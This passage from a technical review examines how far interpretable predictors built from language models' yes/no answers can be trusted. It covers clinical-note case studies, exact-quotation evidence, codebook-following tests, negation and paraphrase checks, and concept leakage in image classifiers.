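In the third case, the model predicted edema for a report that the labeler had marked as negative. The radiologist found that the answers that had contributed most, including "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid", described the report accurately, although they more often point to pneumonia. After reading the whole report, the radiologist concluded that the patient did have edema and that the labeler was wrong.

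The edema case shows the design working as its supporters hope, but it can't show how often this happens, because the team chose it for a prediction that looked right at first sight. Errors in reference labels are common enough to matter. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (2026), a second review examined 83 findings that GPT-5.2 had reported but the human reference lacked, and judged 45 of them probably valid. Such reviews also make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because they don't cover cases where the model and the reference made the same mistake.

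A correct prediction can also hide a fault, which a review of only the wrong predictions would miss. For one report, the model correctly predicted pneumonia, and Flan-T5 had correctly found consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus. Consolidation is a classic sign of pneumonia, yet the model gave it a negative weight. The prediction was still correct because the other answers outweighed it.

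In all four cases, the team could tell from the questions and weights where to look. To find the cause, they also needed other sources, such as the billing codes, the report itself, or a radiologist who knew how colleagues write.

### The paraphrase problem

The question "Is the patient at risk of death?", which McInerney and colleagues warn against, is in plain English, would predict death well, and would have a weight with the expected sign. It would also explain nothing, which is easiest to see if it is the only question on the list. The predictor is then

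$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w\,g(x))}}$$

where $g(x)$ is the soft answer. As long as $w$ is positive, a higher answer always gives a higher risk, so the formula ranks patients exactly as the language model does and has exactly the same AUC. The final rule has only changed the scale. A reader can follow every step of it and still have no idea what in the record made the model think the patient might die.

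Real question lists contain milder versions of this problem. With only the ten questions about billing codes, soft answers predicted death with an AUC of 0.752. Adding the two extra questions raised this to 0.806, close to the 0.816 that Flan-T5 reached when asked about death directly. The team added both questions at once, but "Is the condition life-threatening?" is much more likely to have caused the gain, and it nearly restates the outcome being predicted.

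Adding the two questions also changed the weights. McInerney and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each model's weights were spread. For death in hospital, their figures are equivalent to about seven equally weighted questions before the addition and about three after it, so the prediction relied on fewer answers even though the list was longer.

They conclude that a question should correlate with the outcome but be distinct from it, and that a reader should, where possible, be able to verify the answer in the record. A question can meet one of these conditions but not the other.

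| Question | Outcome | Distinct from the outcome? | Checkable in the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient at risk of death? | Death in hospital | No | No, it asks for a forecast |
| Is the condition life-threatening? | Death in hospital | Barely | Only in part, it asks for a judgement |
| Does this patient have an enlarged cardiomediastinal silhouette? | Enlarged cardiomediastinum | No | Yes |
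| Does this patient have Kerley B lines? | Edema | Yes | Yes, if the report describes them |

The question about the cardiomediastinal silhouette is fairly harmless because anyone can check the answer against the relevant sentence in the report, though the answer doesn't explain the prediction. "Is the condition life-threatening?" is worse because a doctor who disagrees with the answer has no specific sentence to point to. Kerley B lines, thin lines at the edge of the lung that often accompany edema, are the kind of evidence a radiologist would cite as a reason.

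Questions close to the outcome tend to predict better, so the two conditions conflict with accuracy. A developer who keeps whichever questions improve the predictions, as Butler and colleagues' program does, will gradually collect paraphrases of the outcome unless something prevents it. Asking an expert doesn't prevent it either, since "Is the condition life-threatening?" came from the CHiLL team itself. For the X-ray reports, the team did take the precaution of removing consolidation and pleural effusion from the outcomes it reported when both became questions.

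Clinicians can check CHiLL's answers against the radiologist's report, but if the radiologist missed something, a faithful answer will repeat the omission. McInerney and colleagues add that clinicians may not check an answer even when they can, and may let it influence them anyway. They presented CHiLL for research only and said it was far from ready for use.

### Answers backed by a quoted passage

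If nobody has time to search the record, the model could show where it found the answer. In the invented readmission score, a reader who saw "appointment cancelled by clinic" next to "missed appointments: yes" would quickly spot the mistake.

Several of the CHiLL researchers moved in this direction. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) used Flan-T5 to check whether a record contained evidence for a condition and then to describe that evidence in a snippet of about a sentence. A second model scored each snippet, and the average score gave the risk. Snippets contain more detail than yes/no answers, but the model could word them freely. A clinician compared 42 snippets with the reports behind them and judged 5 at least partly made up. Clinicians had earlier rated 3 of those 5 as useful. They also remembered seeing some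 of the false evidence in the record, perhaps because it had once been true. One snippet described a bleeding lesion in the colon that, according to the report, the patient no longer had.

Exact quotation removes part of this risk, because a simple program can check whether the quoted words occur in the source. Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested exact quotation in *Show Your Work*, using the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. They asked three leading models to decide whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both, and to copy out a supporting passage. The models returned a quote that matched the abstract word for word in 83% to 91% of runs. In most of the remaining runs, the model declined to answer and so gave no quote, and invented quotes were rare.

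Relevant quotes were much less common. Other language models, shown only the label and the quote, judged that the quote supported the label in 48% to 79% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash gave the most accurate labels of the three but had the lowest share of quotes that supported them, so a correct label often came with a weak quote. Requiring a quote also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.5% to 72.5%, while the other two models showed no clear change.

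The same gap appears in patients' notes. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) used a small Llama model to extract six symptoms and a family history of bowel cancer from 578 notes. The model had to cite evidence for every yes. On the first pass, 24% of the yes answers were wrong according to a clinician's labels, which covered 4,033 pairs of a note and a finding. An automatic checker then reread the notes and sent 367 answers back for correction, which reduced the error rate among yes answers to 15%.

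Of the 367 flagged answers, only 8 cited text that the checker could not find in the note, while 222 cited text that did not establish the finding. In one example, the model answered yes to abdominal pain and accurately quoted a passage about rectal bleeding. The checker is itself a language model, and most flagged answers kept their original label, so these counts are better evidence of the typical kind of error than of the number of errors. Hooman and colleagues point out that a real quote applied to the wrong finding looks trustworthy and passes a test that only checks whether the quote exists.

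A larger or newer model does not necessarily avoid the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 questions about clinical guidelines, with a quote for every claim. Most models attached a word-for-word quote to over 90% of their claims. The best models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims, while Claude Opus 5, which quoted almost without error, fully supported 37%. When a claim lacked full support, the quote usually covered part of it but left out a detail, such as the week of pregnancy in which to start aspirin. Zhang and colleagues searched the pages Claude Opus 5 had read and found full support for most of its remaining claims, so it had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up. A yes/no answer contains less detail than a sentence of medical advice, so a short quote should fully support it more often.

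A quote that supports an answer may not be what the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) estimated that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful because of post-rationalization, in which a model answers from what it learned in training and then finds a passage to match. A later controlled test, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), planted four words from a claim in a passage and measured how often this alone made the model cite it. The rate was 10.7% overall and ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% across four collections of general, non-medical text. The source of the answer hardly matters to a doctor with one patient, who can check whether the passage shows that the patient lives alone, but it matters to someone who wants to know how the model will answer next month, when the notes may not contain such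 a passage.

The best evidence on checking one patient at a time is encouraging. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, asked three doctors and a medical student to fill in a research database from patients' records, which typically held more than 250 notes each. They worked by hand for half of their patients and corrected a language model's answers for the other half. Clicking on an answer opened the note with the relevant text highlighted. Accuracy was 68% by hand and 89% with the model, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. The study was small, and a single clinician had set the correct answers, but the difference is large. Clinical experts interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) also liked being able to open the highlighted source text. One said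 it "makes it easy to verify", though another still expected that a human would always have to double-check.

All of this concerns yes answers. A no answer usually has no passage to quote, so a reader who wants to check it must read the whole record. In the bowel-cancer notes, 83% of the clinician's labels were negative. The final system missed about 30% of the findings the clinician had marked as present (roughly 210 of 702), and each miss was a no answer without a passage beside it. Hooman and colleagues tried to recover some of the missed findings by reviewing 571 negative answers about which the model had been uncertain. The review corrected 5 of the 53 wrong answers in this group and turned 35 correct answers into false positives.

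*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in language models that act as checkers: they were better at confirming what a clinical note contains than at noticing what it lacks. Neuse and colleagues also list as a limitation that the person reviewing their model's answers could not see any value it had missed. In the readmission score, if the model missed a line about living alone, the logit would be 0.8 lower, and the nurse would see only a "no" with no passage to open.

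## Whether a language model answers the question as it is written

Someone who checks a model's answer against the record assumes that the model was answering the same question. This is risky when the question uses a common word in a special sense. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, leaves labour strikes out of its 2024 definition of "protest", while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events in the news, includes them. A language model's training text uses the word in both senses. If a researcher supplies the Consortium's definition but the model applies the usual one, the researcher will get a count of something else, and the answers alone won't show this.

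Political scientists have studied this problem closely because they write such definitions down in codebooks, the manuals that tell annotators how to label texts.

### Seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2025) collected three codebooks and texts that people had already labelled. The Consortium's codebook sorts news articles about American protests into eight kinds of event. BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, has twelve categories for reports that are typically under 30 words. The Manifesto Project sorts single sentences from party manifestos into 142 policy categories, and its codebook is almost 4,000 words long. The model gets the whole codebook and one text, and returns one label. Each category amounts to a yes/no question, such as whether the report describes a riot as the codebook defines it.

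Some of these definitions are far from everyday usage. In the Pakistani codebook, neither side in a riot can normally be a state force. Halterman and Keith reproduce two of its examples, both of which most readers would misclassify if they saw only the two label names. A mob that beat up police officers during a raid on a gambling den belongs under "violent political demonstration" because the police were involved. A deadly attack by rivals over a piece of land belongs under "riot" because the motive was not political.

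The researchers proposed seven tests. The first four need no hand-labelled texts.

| Test | What the researchers do | What a model that follows the codebook does |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Inspect the output | Returns only labels from the codebook |
| Definition recovery | Submit a definition copied from the codebook | Returns the label of that definition |
| Codebook examples | Submit examples copied from the codebook | Labels them as the codebook does |
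| Order | Reverse or shuffle the categories | Gives every text the same label as before |
| Exclusion rule | Add a rule that a category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, add a sentence about elephants to the text, or do both or neither | Drops the label only when the rule and the elephants are both there |
| Neutral names | Replace names such as RIOT with LABEL_1 and so on | Returns the neutral name of the right definition |
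| Swapped names | Attach each name to another category's definition | Goes by the definition and ignores the familiar name |

Halterman and Keith ran the first four tests on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using the Pakistani data. Three did well on the first three tests, which require only matching one piece of text to another. All four changed some labels when the order changed. The two models given the remaining tests did poorly on the exclusion rule and lost accuracy with both neutral and swapped names.

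Their ordinary accuracy was also low. The researchers had hoped for an F1 of 0.7, a score that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases of a category or assigns the category wrongly. The better of the two models reached 0.57 on the Pakistani reports, 0.65 on the American protests and about 0.2 on the manifestos. The most suspicious result came when the researchers cut down the Pakistani codebook. Mistral-7B scored 0.20 with only label names and one-sentence definitions, and 0.29 with the label names alone. A model that was using the definitions should not do better without them, though neither score is a clean measure of understanding, because both prompts also lacked the reminder about how to format the answer, which had made a difference of 0.11 on its own.

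Individual mistakes also suggested that the model did not follow the written definitions. Mistral-7B labelled a sentence about education spending as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It labelled an article a "rally" when the article's first sentence used that word but the event met the definition of a demonstration.

### Repetitions in 2026

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to score higher. Two groups repeated the tests in 2026, mostly with models of the same generation, and added the numbers needed to interpret the scores.

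In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models code who did what to whom in news reports, using fifteen categories of action. Average F1 rose from 0.46 with label names alone to 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries in this fuller codebook changed 21% of the labels, while accuracy stayed at about 0.62. The models made about as many errors as before, but on different texts, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. F1 was 0.52 when the categories had neutral names and 0.08 when their names were swapped. The last figure is probably too low, because the instructions still contained some of the old names, which contradicted the new ones.

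A model may score low on swapped names because it kept to their familiar meanings or because it failed in some other way. To separate the two, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used Halterman and Keith's datasets and counted how often a model's label matched the reassigned definition and how often it matched the label's original meaning. The remaining replies gave other labels or were unusable.

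| Texts | Mistral-7B, new definition | Mistral-7B, original meaning | Llama-3.3-70B, new definition | Llama-3.3-70B, original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 11% | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 25% | 45% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 0% | 50% |

The Mistral figures are averages over ten rearrangements on 1,000 texts, and the Llama figures come from one rearrangement on 200 texts. The model with ten times as many parameters followed the new definitions more often on two datasets, but it also kept to the original meanings at least as often.

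Halterman and Keith had recommended fine-tuning, which means training the model further on texts that people have labelled. Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of the three datasets, and accuracy under the normal codebook improved in all six cases. When they then reassigned the definitions, the fine-tuned models kept to the original meanings 5 to 29 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. The rate at which the models followed the new definitions rose reliably in only one of the six cases, by 2 points. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the models how earlier coders labelled such texts, but not how to apply a definition.

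Labelled examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Giving Mistral-7B the 20 most similar labelled reports raised its F1 on the Pakistani data from 0.55 to 0.77. A program that took the most common label among those 20 reports, without a language model, achieved 93% of that gain. When every name was given a new definition, Mistral scored about 0.02 against the new definitions if the examples kept their old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 if the examples were relabelled to match. A reader may therefore learn more about what an answer feature means from the examples in the prompt than from the definition.

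Swapping names is a strange test, though, because no researcher calls an assassination a "protest". A model that fails to apply such a definition might still apply a sensible one. People might also make mistakes with swapped names, but He and colleagues did not give human coders the same task.

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) on definitions that researchers use. They collected 25 published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. Each model labelled the same texts as include, exclude or indeterminate under competing definitions, and also under paraphrases that kept a definition's rules but changed its wording. If the models had ignored the definitions, switching to a competing definition would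 have changed about as many labels as a paraphrase.

For protest, switching definitions changed 40% to 47% of the labels on average, depending on the model, while paraphrasing changed 6% to 12%. Switching definitions changed more labels than paraphrasing did for all six concepts and all three models. The labels also changed in the right direction when the Crowd Counting Consortium's definition, which was tightened between 2021 and 2024, was switched from the older version to the newer one. Gemma moved 264 of 3,249 texts from include to exclude and only 10 from exclude to include, and the other two models behaved similarly.

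This is much better than Mistral-7B's record, so the flat claim that language models ignore definitions is out of date. But the result does not show that the models apply definitions correctly, because Mamaev and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with. One of their comparisons does provide a partial check. It used two definitions of assassination that were identical except that one counted only successful attacks, so any text that met the stricter definition also had to meet the looser one. Between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts that a model included under the stricter definition were not included under the looser one. Yet when asked directly about the protest and assassination definitions, Gemma, Qwen and Sonnet each answered 48 or 49 of 50 questions correctly.

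Tests on toxic comments also suggest that models follow the definitions they are given only partly. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models, the newest from early 2025, definitions borrowed from other datasets. Narrow definitions made the models flag too few comments and broad ones too many, as expected if the models were using them. But when a model had misclassified a comment without a definition, adding definitions or examples corrected the error only 35% of the time. Earlier, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, had found that models relied on their own understanding mainly in general tasks and made more use of definitions in specialised ones.

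The model often has no definition to follow, because the 29 questions about brain activity and most of the question lists in the earlier cases come without a codebook. Halterman and Keith, in *What is a protest anyway?*, point out that human annotators would ask what a vague category covers, whereas a language model can apply it without asking. The developer then never learns that the category needed defining.

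### Four checks on one answer

The codebook tests change the instructions. A more general test of whether an answer is faithful works on any yes/no question, and changes the question and the input separately. For example, the question could be the one about missed appointments in the invented readmission score, and the input could be a note that reads "The patient, aged 45, did not attend the clinic on 3 March."

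| Change | Question or note after the change | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Has the patient missed an appointment? | Yes |
| Paraphrase the question | Has the patient failed to turn up for a scheduled visit? | Yes |
| Negate the question | Is it false that the patient has missed an appointment? | No |
| Edit the relevant fact | "The clinic cancelled the visit of the patient, aged 45, on 3 March." | No |
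| Edit an irrelevant fact | "The patient, aged 80, did not attend the clinic on 3 March." | Yes |

Checks where the answer should stay the same and checks where it should change are both necessary, because a model that answers yes to everything passes the paraphrase and the irrelevant edit. The choice of edit also matters. Changing "did not attend" to "attended" would not expose a model that counts cancelled appointments as missed, but the cancellation edit in the table would. A model that gave the wrong answer every time would also pass all four checks, so somebody still has to compare a few answers with the notes.

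If paraphrasing the question changes the model's answer, the weight of 1.2 applies only to the wording it was fitted to. A developer who rewords the question without refitting the score then changes the predictor, which would mislead readers because the list still means the same to them.

The consequences of failing the negation check can be calculated. A score can use the negated question just as well, because

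$$-2 + 1.2\,g = -0.8 - 1.2\,(1-g)$$

where $g$ is the answer to the original question and $1-g$ should be the answer to its negation. For this patient, if the other two answers are no, both versions give a logit of −0.8 and a risk of 31%. If the model also says yes to the negated question, the second version gives −2 and a risk of 12%. In that case the model may be responding to the mere mention of appointments, or it may simply favour yes.

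If the model still answers yes for the cancelled visit, the weight covers more than missed appointments, and a patient who stops missing appointments may see no change in the score. If a model passes this check but changes its answer with the patient's age, part of the 1.2 is a weight on age, which readers can't see from the list of questions.

### How often models pass

Recent measurements cover all four checks, though rarely with the same models or the same kind of text.

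Mamaev and colleagues give the most useful figures on paraphrases. On protest texts, rewording a definition changed 5.6% of Gemma's labels, 8.7% of Qwen's and 12.0% of Sonnet's. If rewording changed each of ten answers independently at Gemma's rate, the lowest of the three, at least one answer would change for 44% of inputs. The team deliberately included borderline protests, so clearer questions should produce fewer changes. On hate speech, rewording changed only 1.4% to 2.2% of labels, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears, because the models excluded almost every text whatever the definition.

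Part of this inconsistency is randomness in the model's output. When the researchers sent Sonnet identical prompts a second time, 8% of its labels changed. For assassination, 12.2% changed, practically the same as the 12.1% for paraphrases. Anyone who tests paraphrases should therefore first measure how often the model's labels change when the prompt is repeated. Gemma and Qwen ran with settings meant to remove this randomness.

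Negation is harder for the models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 mostly open models simple questions in positive and negative forms. In one prompt, they stated that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asked either whether it is true or whether it is false that Savir might be there. They scored each model on the questions whose right answer was yes and on those whose right answer was no, and kept the lower score. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance, because most leaned heavily towards one answer. If a model answers yes for every patient, that feature only shifts the intercept of the final rule, whatever the question is. The yes/no format may be part of the problem, since *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting questions into that form significantly changed models'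 responses.

Leading companies' models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a "not", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer, now wrong, in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The open models they examined repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. These rates probably overstate the problem for a plainly negated yes/no question, because the altered questions are odd and a model may reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error.

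Negation tests are also easy to get wrong. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade other models' output, at first compared "yes" answers across questions with opposite meanings, so it counted judges as inconsistent when they answered both correctly. Its developers noticed that the error rate was nearly identical for every model, which suggested a fault in the test. When the answers are properly matched, a contradiction is strong evidence of an error. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models grading Korean customer-support dialogues, points out that if two equivalent questions get contradictory verdicts, one must be wrong, so the error can be detected without a reference label. The paper advises developers to word requirements positively where they can.

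Codebooks are a good source of test cases for relevant edits. In an example from He and colleagues, an Algerian activist stages a hunger strike, announces one, or ends one after negotiations. Their codebook labels the three versions as a protest, a threat and a concession, respectively, although nearly all the words are the same. The only rate for this kind of edit is discouraging, but it comes from an old, small model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B, acting as the judge, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of the pairs. Some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

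Irrelevant details can change answers too. Hasan and colleagues varied the names and activities in their prompts, which had no bearing on the logic, and found that accuracy shifted with the gender and origin of the names. Mamaev and colleagues accidentally found a more extreme case. They sent texts to Sonnet in batches of up to 50. When the task was to identify fake news from single sentences, Sonnet tended to give a whole batch the same label. When they resubmitted one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels switched from "indeterminate" to "exclude". The definition required facts about the news outlet that the sentences did not contain, so "indeterminate" was arguably right. A predictor fitted to these labels would have learned something about how the researchers had batched the texts.

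### What the model's reasons add

A reader can ask the model why it answered as it did. Mamaev and colleagues collected a short rationale with each label. Their design also gives some independent evidence of what changed the label, because the text stayed the same while the definition changed. They describe four texts that all three models included under one definition and excluded under another. One was about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. One definition of protest requires three participants and the other requires 50, and all three models cited the minimum of 50 when they excluded the text. In all twelve exclusions, the rationale cited the clause on which the two definitions differed.

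That is encouraging, but the researchers picked these texts to illustrate clear cases, so twelve out of twelve does not estimate a general success rate. A rationale can also be right when the answer is wrong. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* describes a judge that correctly identified the relevant behaviour in a dialogue and then applied a negated rule the wrong way round. Someone reading only the rationale would have missed the error. A predictor's final rule uses only the verdict, so the wrong number would go into the sum.

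An explanation that echoes the codebook is weak evidence that the model used the codebook. Halterman and Keith print an explanation in which Mistral-7B justifies the label "violent political demonstration" by repeating the definition almost word for word. Yet the same model did better without definitions than with them, and when Mishra and colleagues reassigned the label names, it matched the old meanings more often than the new ones. It also wrote the label before the explanation, and because a language model produces its output one word at a time, the explanation cannot have contributed to the label. Asking for the reasoning first removes that objection, but it did not make He and colleagues' models follow swapped definitions. The models' F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.15, and they often went back to the original label.

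A model's stated confidence is no better for helping a developer detect a wrong definition. Casanova and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. The average was 87 with no definition, 88 with the right one, and between 85 and 91 with the borrowed ones. The model may well be sure of its answer given the definition it was shown.

The reasons a model gives for its answers are most useful as suggestions for what to test. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether a patient missed an appointment, and cites the note's sentence about the clinic visit on 3 March. A reader can delete that sentence and ask again. If the answer changes to no, the test supports the stated reason. If the answer stays yes, and nothing else in the note mentions a missed visit, it came from something other than the stated reason.

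## When an answer carries more information than its question asks for

A model can follow the wording of a question and still give an answer that carries information the question didn't ask for. Feng, Kothari and colleagues, who use a language model to search for questions, give an example in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024). When asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a gray breast, a person enters 0, but a model that gives soft answers may enter 0.2.

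Answers of 0.2 and 0 both round to no, but the final rule uses the unrounded values. If the answer has a weight of 10, a 0.2 adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of the predicted species by about 7.4. If blue-breasted birds usually get a 0.2 and white-breasted birds a 0, the final rule can distinguish them by a question about gray, and nobody could tell this from the question and its weight.

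This is an example of leakage. Researchers have studied leakage mostly in image classifiers, because several image datasets include human concept labels that can serve as the true answers.

### Defining and measuring leakage

Write $C$ for the true answers to the questions, $\hat{C}$ for the model's answers and $Y$ for the outcome. The model's answers leak if

$$I(\hat{C};\, Y \mid C) > 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means $C$ is already known. In other words, someone who knew every true answer could still predict the outcome better after seeing the model's answers. The question "Is the condition life-threatening?" has a different fault. It explicitly asks for something close to the outcome, so its answers can predict death well without any leakage.

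*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extra information about the outcome from extra information about other concepts. For example, an answer about whether a bird has a gray breast may also depend on the colour of its wings. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) measure extra information about the outcome with their own score, concept-task leakage (CTL). For each question, CTL is how much more the model's answer reveals about the outcome than the true answer does, as a share of the total uncertainty about the outcome. It is zero if the model's answer reveals no more than the true one.

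Moreau and colleagues studied a classifier for illustrated news articles and found that the concepts the model detected poorly leaked the most information about the outcome. Concepts that leaked more also tended to contain more information about each other.

This score can miss leakage, because by the rules of mutual information

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) - I(C; Y) = I(\hat{C}; Y \mid C) - I(C; Y \mid \hat{C})$$

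The last term is the useful information in the true answers that is missing from the model's answers. A model that leaks some information about blue breasts can therefore score zero if it is bad at detecting gray ones, so a positive score is evidence of leakage but a score of zero doesn't rule it out.

### The first warnings

Researchers noticed the problem soon after Koh and colleagues revived concept bottleneck models in 2020. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) examined which parts of an image the concept estimates depended on. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), they found that a network could estimate a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it.

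Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe a model that had to tell whether a digit was odd or even from two concepts, whether it was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both questions was always no and could not help separate odd from even, yet soft answers still improved the prediction. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an experiment on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with soft answers but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, with hard ones.

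As a remedy, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) proposed a model that passes only hard answers to the final rule. Parisini and colleagues hold that such a model "by definition" cannot leak, because its first stage learns the concepts without seeing the outcome and rounding removes the gradations. Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier warned that leakage might be a problem whatever form the answers take.

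### Image classifiers labelled by vision-language models

Debole and colleagues measured the effect of having a vision-language model label the concepts instead of people. They used three datasets that already had human or exact labels for comparison. Shapes3D contains computer-drawn scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect whether a red pill is present. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as hair colour and glasses. The third dataset contains the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Every classifier got the same list of concepts, so differences in the lists could not affect the results.

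One classifier learned its concepts from the existing labels, and another learned them from the yes/no answers of LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model. LaBo's soft answers are similarity scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, so it trains no concept network. The label-free method trains a network to reproduce CLIP's scores, and VLG-CBM trains one on labels from Grounding DINO, a model that locates described objects in an image.

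The quality of the machine labels varied widely. On the birds, 97% of Grounding DINO's labels were right (precision), and they recovered 90% of the human labels (recall). On the faces, the best model was LLaVA, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On the drawn scenes, CLIP did best overall with only 32% and 30%, perhaps because these pictures look unlike anything in its training data.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sorted the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the outcome, weakest first. For each number $\ell$, they trained one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's answers for the same concepts. If the model's answers predict the outcome better, they must contain something that the true values lack. The score averages these advantages, counting negative ones as zero:

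$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\left(F_1^{\text{model}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\ 0\right)$$

The constant $Z$ scales the score so that its maximum is 1. Their disentanglement score is 1 if each answer feature is informative about only one true concept, and 0 if each feature is equally informative about all of them.

| Dataset | Source of concept labels | F1 for the outcome | AUC for the concepts | LEAK | Disentanglement |
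|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes | Existing labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | CLIP, used directly (LaBo) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | CLIP, label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Faces | Existing labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | CLIP, used directly (LaBo) | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
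| | CLIP, label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Birds | Existing labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | CLIP, used directly (LaBo) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP, label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Debole and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions and good concepts are not strongly correlated. On the faces, all five classifiers predicted the outcome almost perfectly, regardless of how good their concepts were. On the birds, the label-free classifier predicted species better than the one trained on Grounding DINO's labels (0.68 against 0.60), although its concepts were far worse. A developer who checked only prediction accuracy would wrongly choose the label-free classifier.

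The classifier with existing labels leaked on all three datasets, and on the birds it leaked most, so the table does not show that human labels prevent leakage. On the faces, its leakage came mainly from a few concepts, above all "big lips" and "bald", while LaBo's total was almost the same but spread thinly over every concept. Low scores can also mislead. The Grounding DINO classifier barely leaked on the drawn scenes, but its answers contained hardly any information about the outcome. LEAK also compares the model's answers with the true ones, so answers that are wrong often enough can hide what they leak, as with the CTL score.

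The concept AUCs are harder to interpret because many are far below 0.5. An AUC of 0.25 would mean that the scores usually rank pictures without the concept above pictures with it. Debole and colleagues attribute the low AUCs to poor labels, but poor labels should normally push an AUC towards 0.5. The large gaps between classifiers probably mean something, but the individual values should not be taken literally. The vision-language models were also small, to keep costs down, and larger ones may label better.

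Better labels help most if they remove consistent errors. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that random labelling mistakes can cancel out in training, but consistent ones, such as always labelling "sky" and "clouds" together, change what the network learns to detect.

A classifier can also predict well from concepts that mean nothing. Suppose an image network describes each picture by internal numbers that vary in only $m$ independent directions. A program mixes these with random weights into $K$ new numbers and gives each one the name of a concept. If $K$ is at least $m$, a final rule can undo the mixing, recover the internal numbers exactly, and make the same predictions as the original network, whatever the names are. This recovery requires the exact values of the new numbers, which hard answers would not supply.

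### Whether the bottleneck ever existed

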